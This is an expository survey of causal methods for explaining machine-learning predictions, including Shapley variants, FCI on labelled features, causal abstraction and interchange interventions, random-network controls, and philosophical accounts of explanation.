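An analyst can measure how much an attribution depends on each arrow without knowing the true graph. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*. Their method, like asymmetric Shapley, uses only orders in which causes precede effects. It also gives each feature a weight, and features with larger weights tend to come later in the permitted orders. With equal weights, all permitted orders are equally likely.

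Lee and colleagues used a neural network that predicts from 12 census features whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Their attributions divide the network's average probability for the correct answer, so the attributions describe its performance across many people instead of one prediction. One graph placed age, race, sex and native country before everything else. A more detailed graph had 26 arrows, including one from education to occupation. ChatGPT suggested the added relations, and Lee and colleagues say they make no causal claim for the graph. The attributions differed noticeably between the two graphs, although the network and data were the same.

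Lee and colleagues then altered the detailed graph and measured how far the attributions moved. Their measure was the length of the difference between the old and new attribution vectors, divided by the length of the old vector. Most changes to a single arrow moved the attributions by less than 5%. A few deletions moved them much more, as did cutting the graph into two equal parts.

These changes are small partly because the method uses the graph only to order the features. An arrow has no effect if a longer route already imposes the same order, so the method can't distinguish a direct influence of age on occupation from one that runs entirely through education. Of the 26 arrows, 14 were redundant in this way, and the test of single deletions covered only the other 12.

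The single-arrow tests also covered deleting and adding arrows but not reversing them, which was the most harmful error in the gene simulation. In the sleep example, the asymmetric attributions are 0.4 for sleep and 0.1 for stress. Deleting the arrow gives 0.2 and 0.3, a 69% change on Lee and colleagues' measure, while reversing it gives 0 and 0.5, a 137% change.

Varying the weights shows which attributions depend on the parts of the feature order that the graph does not fix. The attributions for native country and household relationship were unstable, while the one for marital status hardly changed. Capital gains contributed 0.0166 to the average probability when the network had already been given marital status but not capital losses, and 0.0204 when it had been given capital losses but not marital status. A single figure for capital gains averages over cases like these, and the graph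 influences how often each case occurs.

These tests can help the analyst decide how much evidence each arrow needs. If changing an arrow shifts the attributions by 2%, a rough justification may be enough. If reversing an arrow moves most of the credit from one feature to another, as it does with sleep and stress, the analyst should find direct evidence for its direction or report the attributions under both graphs. An attribution that is stable across the graphs may still be wrong if they all omit the same common cause.

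## Learning a graph over readable features and a model's predictions

Omitted common causes are especially likely when a graph uses features that people can name instead of the model's own inputs, such as pixels. People choose which features of a chest X-ray to label, for example, and the network may respond to one that nobody labelled, such as the lighting. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) propose learning the graph with an algorithm that allows for omitted common causes. Their method has four steps.

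1. Train the model as usual on the raw inputs, such as pixels.
2. Collect human-readable labels for each input and record the model's prediction for it.
3. Run the FCI algorithm on the labels and predictions together, forbidding any arrow out of the prediction.
4. Read from the edges which features are causes, possible causes or non-causes of the prediction.

The restriction in step 3 is easy to defend, because a program's output can't change what was in the picture. The graph leaves out the true diagnosis. Sani and colleagues assume that a disease produces the visible features, the features produce the pixels, and the pixels determine the prediction. If the network responds to only one of two features that the disease produces, its predictions will still be associated with the other. The method is meant to identify which of the two the network responds to.

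### FCI and its edge marks

Fast Causal Inference (FCI) deletes lines between variables as PC does, but doesn't assume that the data include every common cause. It outputs a partial ancestral graph (PAG), which shows what all the causal graphs that fit the independences have in common, including graphs with hidden variables.

Each end of an edge in a PAG has a mark. On an edge between A and B, a tail at A means that A causes B, directly or indirectly. An arrowhead at A means that A does not cause B. A circle at A means that A causes B in some of the possible graphs but not in others. When arrows out of the prediction are forbidden, a feature can relate to the prediction in four ways.

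| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Feature → prediction | The feature is a cause, perhaps through other variables. The two may share a hidden common cause as well. |
| Feature ∘→ prediction | The feature may be a cause, or a hidden common cause may account for the whole association. |
| Feature ↔ prediction | The feature is not a cause. The two share a hidden common cause. |
| No edge | The two are independent given some set of the other labels. The feature may still act through another labelled feature. |

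*Root Cause Analysis with Latent Confounders using Partial Ancestral Graphs* (2026) defines the two-headed edge in the same way. The edge shows that something is missing from the graph, but not what it is. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* likewise distinguishes detecting a hidden common cause from identifying it, which requires further assumptions.

### Bars, circles and rectangles

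Sani and colleagues first tried the method on 5,000 simulated black-and-white images, each containing some mix of a horizontal bar (H), a vertical bar (V), a circle (C) and a rectangle (R), plus random noise. An imaginary research subject responds to some images and not to others. For each image, the simulation draws a number U evenly between 0 and 1. The image has a horizontal bar with probability U and a vertical bar with probability 1 − U, so one bar makes the other less likely. Half the images have a circle, independently of the bars. The remaining probabilities are

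P(rectangle) = expit(0.75H + 0.5C)

P(response) = expit(−0.5 + 2.5V + 1.75C)

where each letter is 1 if the shape is present and 0 if not, and expit(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Only vertical bars and circles affect the response.

Sani and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the response from the pixels, and it was right for 81% of 2,000 new images. The best possible rule is to predict a response whenever the image has a vertical bar or a circle. Because the responses are partly random, the equations imply that even this rule would be right only 81.4% of the time. The network therefore probably follows something close to it.

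They then deliberately withheld the circle label and ran FCI on the other three shapes and the predictions. If the network uses the two shapes that matter, the true graph is a ring:

H ← U → V → prediction ← C → R ← H

By d-separation, the labelled variables have two independences:

- The horizontal bar and the prediction are independent given the vertical bar. Holding the vertical bar fixed blocks the path through U, and the collider at the rectangle already blocks the other path.
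- The vertical bar and the rectangle are independent given the horizontal bar, which blocks the path through U. The collider at the prediction blocks the other path.

FCI deletes the lines between these two pairs and keeps the other four. It then looks for colliders. The horizontal bar and the prediction both touch the rectangle but not each other, and FCI separated them without holding the rectangle fixed. The rectangle must be a collider, so both of its edges get an arrowhead at the rectangle. By the same reasoning, the vertical bar and the rectangle both touch the prediction, and FCI separated them without holding the prediction fixed, so both of the prediction's edges get an arrowhead at the prediction. The edge between the rectangle and the prediction now has an arrowhead at each end:

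rectangle ↔ prediction

This is correct. Drawing a rectangle would not change the prediction, and the two are linked by a circle that nobody labelled.

The paper describes the horizontal bar as independent of the outcome when nothing else is held fixed, but its equations imply that the two are dependent. The subject responds to about 69% of images with a horizontal bar and 81% of images without one, because images with a horizontal bar are less likely to have a vertical one. If FCI had found the horizontal bar and the prediction independent without holding the vertical bar fixed, it would have treated the vertical bar as a collider and wrongly ruled it out as a cause.

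FCI can't establish that the vertical bar is a cause of the prediction. It returns the edge vertical bar ∘→ prediction because another graph implies the same independences. In that graph, vertical bars cause horizontal bars, which cause rectangles, while one unlabelled feature links the vertical bar to the prediction and another links the rectangle to it. Sani and colleagues therefore call the vertical bar a "(possible) cause".

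The two-headed edge also depends on a weak association between rectangles and predicted responses. Circles make both more likely. But rectangles tend to appear with horizontal bars, which make vertical bars less likely and so make predicted responses less likely too. These influences nearly cancel. If the network follows the best rule, rectangles appear in about 65% of the images for which it predicts a response and 62% of the others. A standard test at the 5% level would detect this difference in 5,000 images only about 58% of the time. If the test misses it, FCI deletes the edge, which is the only sign that a label is missing. Sani and colleagues report one graph from this simulation, so it shows that the method can find the right answer but doesn't show how reliably it does so.

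### Birds and chest X-rays

For a test on real photographs, Sani and colleagues used a public collection of bird pictures, each with 312 yes-or-no labels. They sorted the species into nine groups, such as gulls and sparrows, kept 3,538 images so that the groups were roughly equal in size, and combined the labels into 26 features. Their network identified the group correctly in 86.57% of the test images. They then ran FCI on 50 bootstrap replicates (random samples drawn with replacement from the data) and counted how often each feature appeared as a cause or possible cause. Wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape did so most often.

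The X-ray study was much smaller. It used 239 images, 120 of them from patients with pneumonia, and seven findings that software had extracted from radiologists' reports. The network classified 74.55% of the test images correctly, but with only about 50 test images, the margin of error is around 12 percentage points. Over 100 replicates, the findings consistently identified as causes or possible causes were atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), infiltration (abnormal material in the lung) and effusion (fluid around the lung).

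Sani and colleagues also applied SHAP and another standard explanation method, LIME, to the same networks. Both highlighted regions of the image. A highlighted wing does not show whether the network responded to the wing's shape or its pattern. A graph of labelled features can separate the two, provided that its edges are correct.

It is unknown whether the findings are right. Sani and colleagues concluded that FCI gave useful information, but they call this a "subjective assessment" and say they have no expertise in bird classification or lung physiology. The stable findings are medically plausible, but a plausible explanation of a network can still be false, and a badly trained network may depend on something no doctor would consider.

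The missing edges are also uncertain. The published grouping of the bird labels combines blue, yellow and red into one category to keep the number of categories small. A network that distinguished blue birds from red ones could therefore appear not to use colour. Sani and colleagues suggest that the network may need tuning to use more features of the birds, but it may already use features that the grouped labels don't capture.

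### Why a stable edge can be wrong

The stability score counts possible causes together with causes, so a feature that the network ignores can score highly. Suppose a network detects pneumonia only from a cloudy patch that nobody labelled. Pneumonia produces the patch and also makes effusion, infiltration and atelectasis more common. All three findings are then associated with the prediction and with one another, no matter which other variables FCI conditions on, so FCI keeps every edge. Arrows out of the prediction are banned, so each edge between a finding and the prediction gets an arrowhead at the prediction and keeps a circle at the finding. With enough data, all three findings would be possible causes in almost every replicate, although the network uses none of them.

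In the X-ray study, the edges from the three stable findings were sometimes → and sometimes ∘→. If the independence tests are correct, only the → edges are evidence against this explanation. Separate counts for the two kinds of edge would have been more informative. Sani and colleagues acknowledge that the results may be only weakly informative when the data can't rule out hidden common causes.

The choice of images adds to the problem. The controls were X-rays whose reports listed "no findings", so any image with one of the seven findings came from the pneumonia group. The findings would therefore predict pneumonia in this dataset even if they were unrelated to it among ordinary patients. Every bootstrap replicate is drawn from the same images, so agreement between replicates can't reveal this bias.

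Errors in the labels can also create edges, because the network computes its prediction from the pixels, not the labels. In the shapes example, suppose somebody mislabels the vertical bar in a random 10% of images. Among images labelled as having a vertical bar, a network following the best rule would predict a response for 97% of those without a horizontal bar and 91% of those with one. The horizontal bar and the prediction are therefore no longer independent given the recorded label. With enough images, FCI would keep an edge between them and report all three labelled shapes as possible causes. The two-headed edge that warned about the circle would disappear.

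Labels that determine one another cause the opposite error. If a dataset has one label for plain wings and another for patterned wings, and every bird has exactly one of the two, then fixing one label also fixes the other. An independence test that holds the first label fixed will find no association between the second label and the prediction, and FCI may delete an edge that belongs in the graph. Sani and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the features carefully beforehand.

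The result also depends on the significance threshold for the independence tests. *See Me, Believe Me* (2024) ran FCI on the same data at thresholds of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and both the edges and their directions changed. An analyst can easily repeat this check, and should distrust an edge that appears at only one threshold. An edge that appears at all of them may still result from a biased sample or bad labels.

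Assuming that there are no hidden common causes gives a more definite but riskier answer. *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations* (Li, Tran and colleagues, 2022) makes this assumption and treats every feature that remains directly linked to the prediction as its cause. This is reasonable when the features are all of the model's inputs, since nothing else can then affect the prediction. In the shapes example with the circle withheld, the method would treat the rectangle as a cause and estimate that it raises the chance of a predicted response by about 6 percentage points, averaged over images with and without a vertical bar, when its true effect is zero.

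### Editing the input

An analyst who can run the model can test more directly whether rectangles affect its predictions by adding a rectangle to a few hundred of the simulated images and running the network again. This test requires no assumption about faithfulness or hidden causes. FCI needs only a record of past predictions, so it is most useful for models that outsiders can't query, or for features that nobody can edit convincingly.

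Sani and colleagues describe two cases in which editing images exposed a problem. In one, researchers tested a commercial network on the same pictures of skin lesions with and without violet markings, and found that the markings affected how often it classified a lesion as cancerous. In the other, Google's image-labelling service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a gun, but labelled it a monocular after somebody crudely recoloured the hand beige. The second test used a single image, and the edit may have changed more than skin colour.

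Realistic edits usually require a causal graph of the features because changing one feature might also mean changing others, such as making the hair grey when making a face look older. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) combine a structural causal model of the features, a program that redraws a photograph to match changed features, and the classifier under study. To explain a prediction, they change one feature, use the causal model to update the features that depend on it, redraw the picture and run the classifier again. The explanation is the probability that the change would have altered the prediction.

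They showed this on a classifier that judges whether a celebrity looks young. Adding glasses did not change its answer for either of two people, but turning the man's hair grey made it classify him as old. The causal model includes whether the person is actually young, which Bjøru and colleagues keep separate from the classifier's answer. Making a person older in the causal model raises the chance of grey hair and glasses.

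This replaces FCI's assumptions with others. The causal model has no hidden common causes, and a language model chose the direction of its arrows. The image generator must also change only what the causal model specifies. If it adds wrinkles when turning hair grey, the test can't separate their effects. An analyst can look for such mistakes in the edited pictures, but a hidden common cause is harder to detect.

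### Explanations checked against known causal models

Some recent work still checks causal explanations only by comparing them with other explanations. In *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models*, Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio (2026) ran FCI on Titanic passenger records and diabetes medical records, and found that the important features largely matched those from SHAP and a decision tree. But they ran FCI on the recorded outcomes, such as who survived, rather than on a model's predictions. FCI would therefore have produced the same graph for a model that ignored passengers' sex. They present the results as hypotheses and leave for future work any tests of how well the explanations reflect a model's behaviour.

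A stronger check needs data in which the effect of each feature on the model is known. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, built three such datasets: interviews with nurses about the risk of workplace violence, posts describing symptoms, and personal statements by job applicants. For each dataset, they wrote a structural causal model with at least eight features, such as age, education and race. GPT-4o then turned each set of feature values into a text, following a fixed outline and a fictional author's background.

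To find the effect of a feature, they changed its value, used the same noise terms to recalculate the features that depend on it, and had GPT-4o write the text again with the same outline and background. They treated the resulting change in the studied model's prediction as the correct answer and scored the explanations against it. They tested eight explanation methods on five models. The table gives averages for four of the methods. An error of 0 is perfect, and the last column shows how often a method correctly ordered the effects of two changes.

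| Method | Error | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Find a similar text with the changed feature, using a network trained on the task | 0.34 | 74% |
| Find a text whose predicted features match | 0.44 | 69% |
| Ask a language model to edit the text | 0.55 | 49% |
| Erase the feature from the model's internal values (symptom posts only) | 0.65 | 46% |

The low score for edited texts is surprising, because the same approach had done best on an earlier benchmark, CEBaB, where people edited short restaurant reviews to provide the correct answers. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on CEBaB because they edit much as people do, and that such edits don't follow the process that generates the texts in Toker and colleagues' datasets. The comparison probably favours the matching methods somewhat, since they pick from texts generated by that process. A minimal edit can also fairly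 test how the model responds to wording, even if it doesn't reproduce everything that would change if an applicant had a different education.

Even the best method made mistakes that would matter in an audit. For GPT-4o's assessments of job applicants, the three features with the largest effects were work experience, education and race. The method listed education, work experience and age, so an auditor relying on it could have overlooked race.

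The benchmark also measures how far a model's predictions depart from the process behind the texts. In the nurse interviews, changing a nurse's age shifted the probabilities of the true risk categories by a total of 1.154, but shifted those of GPT-4o's predictions by only 0.300.

Toker and colleagues did not test FCI, but their datasets would be well suited to testing it. An analyst could withhold one feature, as Sani and colleagues withheld the circle, run FCI on the rest, and count how often the resulting graph shows a non-causal association as causal.

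## Proposing a graph of a network's internal computation and testing it by intervention

FCI works from recorded predictions, but an analyst with access to a neural network's internals can overwrite a component's value partway through a run and see what changes. The network's wiring is already a causal graph with no hidden common causes, since each neuron's value depends only on the neurons that feed into it. The causal hierarchy theorem limits what can be learned about interventions from observations, so it doesn't restrict an analyst who can carry out the interventions.

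But that graph may have millions of nodes. In a post for the Stanford AI Lab blog, Atticus Geiger and colleagues note that anyone can work through a network's arithmetic step by step, but that doing so doesn't answer questions such as whether the network treats all groups fairly. To answer such questions, someone has to choose a much smaller graph whose variables people understand. Researchers call the search for such graphs mechanistic interpretability.

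Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, distinguish two ways of searching for a graph of a network's computation. Some researchers first look for a circuit, a small set of neurons and connections that reproduces a behaviour on its own, then work out what each part does. In 2022, for example, Kevin Wang and colleagues described a circuit in the language model GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. Other researchers start with an algorithm, written as a small causal graph, and look for the parts of the network that carry it out.

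### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a small graph correctly summarises a larger system. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability and fits many of the field's methods into it. An analyst needs a small graph with an equation for each variable, and an alignment that matches each variable to a part of the network. The analyst tests the alignment with interchange interventions, which copy an internal value from one run of the network into another.

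Suppose a network takes three numbers, a, b and c, and always outputs their sum. Its perfect accuracy doesn't show how it computes that sum. It might first compute S = a + b and then add c, or first compute T = b + c and then add a. An analyst might suspect that one hidden neuron, L, holds the intermediate sum.

1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3). The output is 6.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 7), and record the value of L. The output is 16.
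3. Run it on the base input again, but overwrite L with the recorded value and let the rest of the computation continue.

If L holds a + b, the swap brings in 4 + 5 = 9 from the source and keeps c = 3 from the base, so the output should be 12. If L holds b + c, the swap brings in 5 + 7 = 12 and keeps a = 1, so the output should be 13. If the output stays at 6, L probably has no role in the sum.

An output of 13 would still leave some doubt, because a graph that first adds a and c also predicts 4 + 7 + 2 = 13. The predictions match because a and b both rise by 3 between the base and the source. If the base were (1, 5, 3), the three graphs would predict 12, 13 and 16.

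A single swap is therefore weak evidence, and analysts report the result over many pairs as interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = pairs for which the network and the graph give the same output after the swap / all base–source pairs tested

If interchange intervention accuracy is 100% for every variable in the graph on all possible pairs of inputs, the graph is a causal abstraction of the network under that alignment. In practice, people usually test a random sample of pairs. Stanford AI Lab's post reports that a network can do its task perfectly and still have imperfect interchange intervention accuracy, so it measures something that ordinary accuracy doesn't.

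How good a score is depends on how often a wrong graph would agree by chance. If L really holds a + b and the inputs are random digits from 0 to 9, the b + c graph still predicts the right output for 6.7% of pairs. When the output is yes or no, a wrong graph may agree half the time or more.

Networks often spread one variable over many neurons. Suppose two neurons hold u = 2(a + b) + c and v = a + b, and the network outputs u − v. Copying only v from the source gives 9 − 9 = 0, and copying only u gives 25 − 3 = 22. Neither output fits any of the graphs. The analyst has to convert the two neurons into new coordinates, a + b = v and c = u − 2v, replace a + b with its source value, and convert back. This gives u = 21 and v = 9, so the output is 12, as the a + b graph predicts. Distributed alignment search, a popular method, uses gradient descent to find such coordinates because there are too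 many alignments to try one by one.

People who can still train the network can instead choose a graph first and train the network to match it. Stanford AI Lab's post describes interchange intervention training, which rewards a network for giving the output that the chosen graph predicts after each swap. This reduces the need to search for a graph after training.

### Several graphs that fit the same network

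A perfect score doesn't show that a graph is the only one that fits. Suppose the adding network has a hidden layer of three neurons that hold a, b and c, and the output neuron adds them. If the analyst aligns S with the first two neurons, swapping both gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as the a + b graph predicts. If the analyst aligns T with the last two, swapping those gives 1 + 5 + 7 = 13, as the b + c graph predicts. Both graphs score 100% across all possible pairs, even though the network never computes either intermediate sum.

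Both graphs correctly predict what happens after their own swaps, but this doesn't show that the network "first adds a and b". Copying the first neuron alone would change the output to 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, which shows that a and b are still separate at this layer.

Méloux and colleagues measured how common the problem is in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had on average 535.8 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates, or about 45,500 in total. They also started from two algorithms for computing XOR and found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

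Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced these counts, but only up to about four gates.

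Counting these explanations separately overstates how much some of them conflict. In another XOR network of the same size, one neuron counts as a NAND gate (off only when both inputs are on) if the analyst sets the threshold between off and on at −0.003, and as a NOR gate (on only when both inputs are off) if the threshold is 0.321. The neuron's value apparently falls as more inputs are on, so both labels are coarse descriptions of the same quantity, the number of inputs that are on. Allowing variables with three values would merge many such pairs, but not circuits that place the computation in different neurons.

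Nobody can count all the circuits in a large language model, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to such models. But when they trained a somewhat larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

Redundancy is one reason to expect the ambiguity between circuits to persist. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimal example. An input X is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. If either node is switched off, the other still produces the right output. Two circuits of one node each therefore fit perfectly, and preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle which to choose, because A and B play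 identical roles in the network.

Setting one node at a time resolves this case. If X is 0 and the analyst sets A to 1, the output becomes 1, which the circuit containing only B does not predict. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts the result of every such intervention. Testing more kinds of intervention can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly. In a large network, though, the backup route may operate only in some contexts, and the analyst may not know which interventions would reveal it.

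### Graphs that fit random networks

Results become even less informative when the alignment can take any form. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any network can then match any algorithm, under fairly weak assumptions. Roughly, different inputs must lead to different internal values, and the layers after the intervention must be able to produce every output. The internal values then contain all the information in the input, so a complicated enough alignment can carry out the algorithm's computation itself.

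They confirmed this with language models whose weights were random. Flexible alignments reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on a task of completing a sentence with the right name, like the one Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small, even though a random model can't do the task. Earlier research on a simpler task had found the first layer easier to match to the algorithm than later layers, but this difference disappeared with flexible alignments.

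In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, without correction for multiple tests, found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named after this experiment, collects similar findings from AI, where researchers have used feature attributions, circuit searches and several other methods to produce plausible explanations of random networks. It also gives a demonstration using BERT, a language model from 2018, with random weights. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal values, could partly tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the values inside this untrained model.

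### Restricting alignments and adding controls

Researchers usually respond to the theorem about unrestricted alignments by restricting them, normally to rotations or other linear maps. The theorem then no longer applies, but the analyst has to assume that networks store the relevant variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues reported in their 2025 paper on computational explanation that nobody knew of a causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly, although there are some examples in small networks trained on artificial tasks. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that they regard as strong evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly. For large language models, the restriction seems a reasonable starting point, as long as the analyst states the assumption of linearity.

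Even linear alignments can match a graph that the network doesn't follow. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical English language model with an extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female but affects nothing. Another direction in the model's internal values controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear alignment can combine the neuron with this direction, so that copying the "gender" value from one sentence to another changes "is" to "are". The swaps would support a graph in which gender determines the verb, although it never does so in the model's normal use.

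The adding network can show a similar problem. Suppose a layer holds u = a + b + c and v = a + b − c, and the output is u. The full sum is already in u, and v has no effect on the output. An analyst can still define a + b as (u + v)/2 and c as (u − v)/2. Swapping in a + b = 9 from the source while keeping c = 3 gives u = 12, as the a + b graph predicts, and the prediction holds for every pair of inputs. The alignment is a rotation apart from its scale, so restricting the search to rotations would not rule it out. Overwriting v alone would reveal the problem, because the output never changes.

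Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such features in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues had earlier responded to a related criticism by arguing that there is nothing inherently wrong with an intervention that uses directions the network normally ignores. That defence is fair if the aim is to control the output, but much less convincing if the aim is to explain how the network normally produces it.

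Another safeguard is to test the alignment on new inputs. The analyst can test an alignment found on sums of numbers below 50 on larger numbers, or one found on a single sentence pattern on other patterns. This can expose an alignment that merely fits the examples used to find it. It can't distinguish between graphs that agree on every input, as the a + b and b + c graphs do in the network that holds a, b and c separately. XOR has only four possible inputs, so apart from noise there are no new ones to try.

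Comparison with random networks addresses the dead salmon problem directly. The analyst randomises the network's weights, repeats the whole analysis, and does this B times. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If an unrestricted alignment scores 100% on the real network and on all 20 random ones, the p-value is 1, so the perfect score is no evidence that the trained network implements the algorithm.

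*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to probes, with 100 random networks in each case. Probes predicting the sentiment of film reviews from BERT did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but not significantly better than probes on the random models at any layer. Probes predicting parts of speech did significantly better on the trained model only at the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already in the representations of individual words and survives a pass through random layers. A third experiment kept a trained model's word representations and randomised only the later layers. The trained model's final layers predicted the location of places from their names significantly better than the random ones.

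The choice of random network therefore determines what the test can show. Randomising the whole network tests whether training matters at all, while keeping the trained word representations and randomising the rest tests what the later layers add. Neither test can distinguish between two graphs that both fit the trained network much better than the random ones. An analyst could also report how complex an alignment the trained and random networks each need, since Sutter, Minder and colleagues found that simpler alignments were enough for a perfect score as training progressed.

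### Stating what an internal experiment establishes

Joshi and colleagues propose that, with every claim about a model's internals, researchers state the exact quantity they estimated, the interventions they allowed, and the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. They illustrate this with a language model that refuses some requests.

| Question | Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
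|---|---|---|---|
| Do some internal values predict refusal? | Recorded values for prompts that the model refused or answered | An observer can predict refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Does changing the values change refusal? | Refusal rates after overwriting the values | Changing them changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only mechanism, or the result holds for new ways of tricking the model |
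| Would a change have made the model refuse one harmful prompt that it answered? | An account of that same run with different values | The change would have led to refusal in that run | The same change works for other prompts |

Suppose a researcher overwrites the values at one layer and the refusal rate on a set of harmful prompts rises from 20% to 90%. The estimated effect of overwriting that layer with those particular values is a rise of 70 percentage points on those prompts. This result is consistent with any mechanism that would produce the same rise, so the researcher has found a way to cause refusal but hasn't shown that refusal depends on this layer. Restoring and removing the values in separate tests gives evidence about both, though another layer may compensate when this one is disabled.

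Researchers often steer a model by adding a fixed direction to its internal values, and find that refusals increase with the amount they add. Joshi and colleagues accept this as evidence that the direction can control refusal, but not as evidence that the model has an internal variable for refusal, because the direction may mix several concepts or push the model into a state that it rarely reaches on its own. The evidence for such a variable would be stronger if the same direction worked on quite different prompts and had little effect on anything other than refusal.

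They are probably too pessimistic in the third row of the table, where they describe claims about what would have happened in an individual case as largely unverifiable. That is true of patients in a drug trial, but a researcher can rerun a language model on the same prompt, with the same random seed and one internal value changed, and observe the result. Claims about a concept are harder to verify, such as the claim that the model would have refused if it had "recognised" the request as harmful, because they also depend on the alignment between the concept and the internal values.

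Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals to see how closely the wording followed the evidence. In about 54% of the claims, the wording could suggest a stronger kind of conclusion than the method supports. In a typical example, researchers change some components, see an effect and report "the circuit" for a behaviour. The figure falls to 47% if such conventional phrases aren't counted. Language models classified the claims, with some human checks, and agreed with one another only moderately. The study assessed only wording, so a paper that used a strong phrase in its abstract and qualified it later still counted as overstating its evidence.

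Researchers need to narrow the explanations more for some uses than for others. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model may require finding only the right group of directions, without separating the related concepts within it. Editing a single fact stored in the model requires identifying individual elements, because changing a mixture of them could alter other facts too.

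## Whether a graph drawn after fitting explains the predictions

People can disagree about whether a graph explains a model's predictions even when the graph correctly predicts the results of interventions on the model. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what an explanation is.

### Woodward's account of explanation

The best-known causal account comes from James Woodward's book *Making Things Happen* (2003). On this account, an explanation of why Y has the value y consists of a generalisation that relates X to Y and a statement that X has the value x. It has to meet three conditions:

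1. The generalisation and the statement about X are at least approximately true.
2. According to the generalisation, Y takes the value y when an intervention sets X to x.
3. Some intervention would change X to another value, and the generalisation correctly gives the different value that Y would then take.

The third condition matters most. White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, recall a counterexample to the older view that explaining an event means deriving it from a general law. Every man who takes birth control pills avoids pregnancy, and John Jones takes them, so he avoids pregnancy. The derivation is valid but explains nothing, because he would not become pregnant if he stopped taking them.

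Associations with a model's predictions can fail in the same way. In the sleep survey, poor sleep is a good guide to the model's prediction, yet entering a different sleep score changes nothing. The case for causal graphs is then:

- To explain a prediction is to say what would have changed it under an intervention.
- Associations between features and predictions do not say this.
- A correct causal graph, together with its equations, does.
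- Therefore a correct causal graph can explain a prediction, and associations alone cannot.

The argument seems sound to anyone who accepts the first premise. People ask for explanations for other reasons too, but a rejected loan applicant usually wants to know what would have changed the decision. Even Buijsman, who denies that a model's inputs cause its output, accepts this kind of dependence as explanatory.

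The conclusion applies only to a correct graph, so it supports a drawn graph less than it first appears to. As Janzing and colleagues argued, a graph of the model needs no arrows among the features. Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, imagines a patient, Jack, to whom a model has given an unexpected diagnosis. If lowering the heart rate in his record, with everything else fixed, removes the diagnosis, then his heart rate is causally responsible for the prediction. A graph with one arrow from each input to the prediction, and the fitted function as its equation, is enough to support that claim. That equation meets Woodward's conditions, but for a large network it has millions of weights, so it doesn't help Jack or his doctor much.

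None of the three conditions depends on when the generalisation was written down. A graph drawn a year after training can meet them, and drawing it before training doesn't guarantee that it will.

### What a single counterfactual leaves out

Explanation software often reports only one counterfactual. In White and d'Avila Garcez's example, a bank's model rejects Mr Jones, a 45-year-old graduate who earns $32,000, and the software reports that the model would have approved him at $35,000. They argue that a counterfactual by itself explains little because it supplies no causal equation, and a satisfactory explanation needs both an equation and instances of it. The software would report the same counterfactual if income had no effect on the model's decision below $35,000, or if the model would have approved Mr Jones at $34,000 had he also enrolled on an MBA.

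The program CLEAR fits a regression to the model's behaviour around one case and checks the regression against counterfactuals obtained by running the model. In one example, a neural network gave a person a 0.26 probability of earning more than $50,000 a year. Changing the person's marital status to "married" raised this to 0.57. CLEAR's equation gave 0.61 for the same change, so CLEAR reported an error of 0.04. That error is probably the most useful number in CLEAR's report, since the user can judge from it how far to trust the equation.

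Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, asks whether counterfactuals provide any causal understanding without being analysed in the framework of Pearl and Woodward. Woodward counts X as a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables, if some intervention on X would change Y while the other variables in the set stay fixed. If a true counterfactual changes one input and reverses the decision, that input meets this definition. If several inputs change together, Baron treats the whole group as the cause and each input as part of it. He concludes that counterfactuals always provide some causal information but may not provide all of it.

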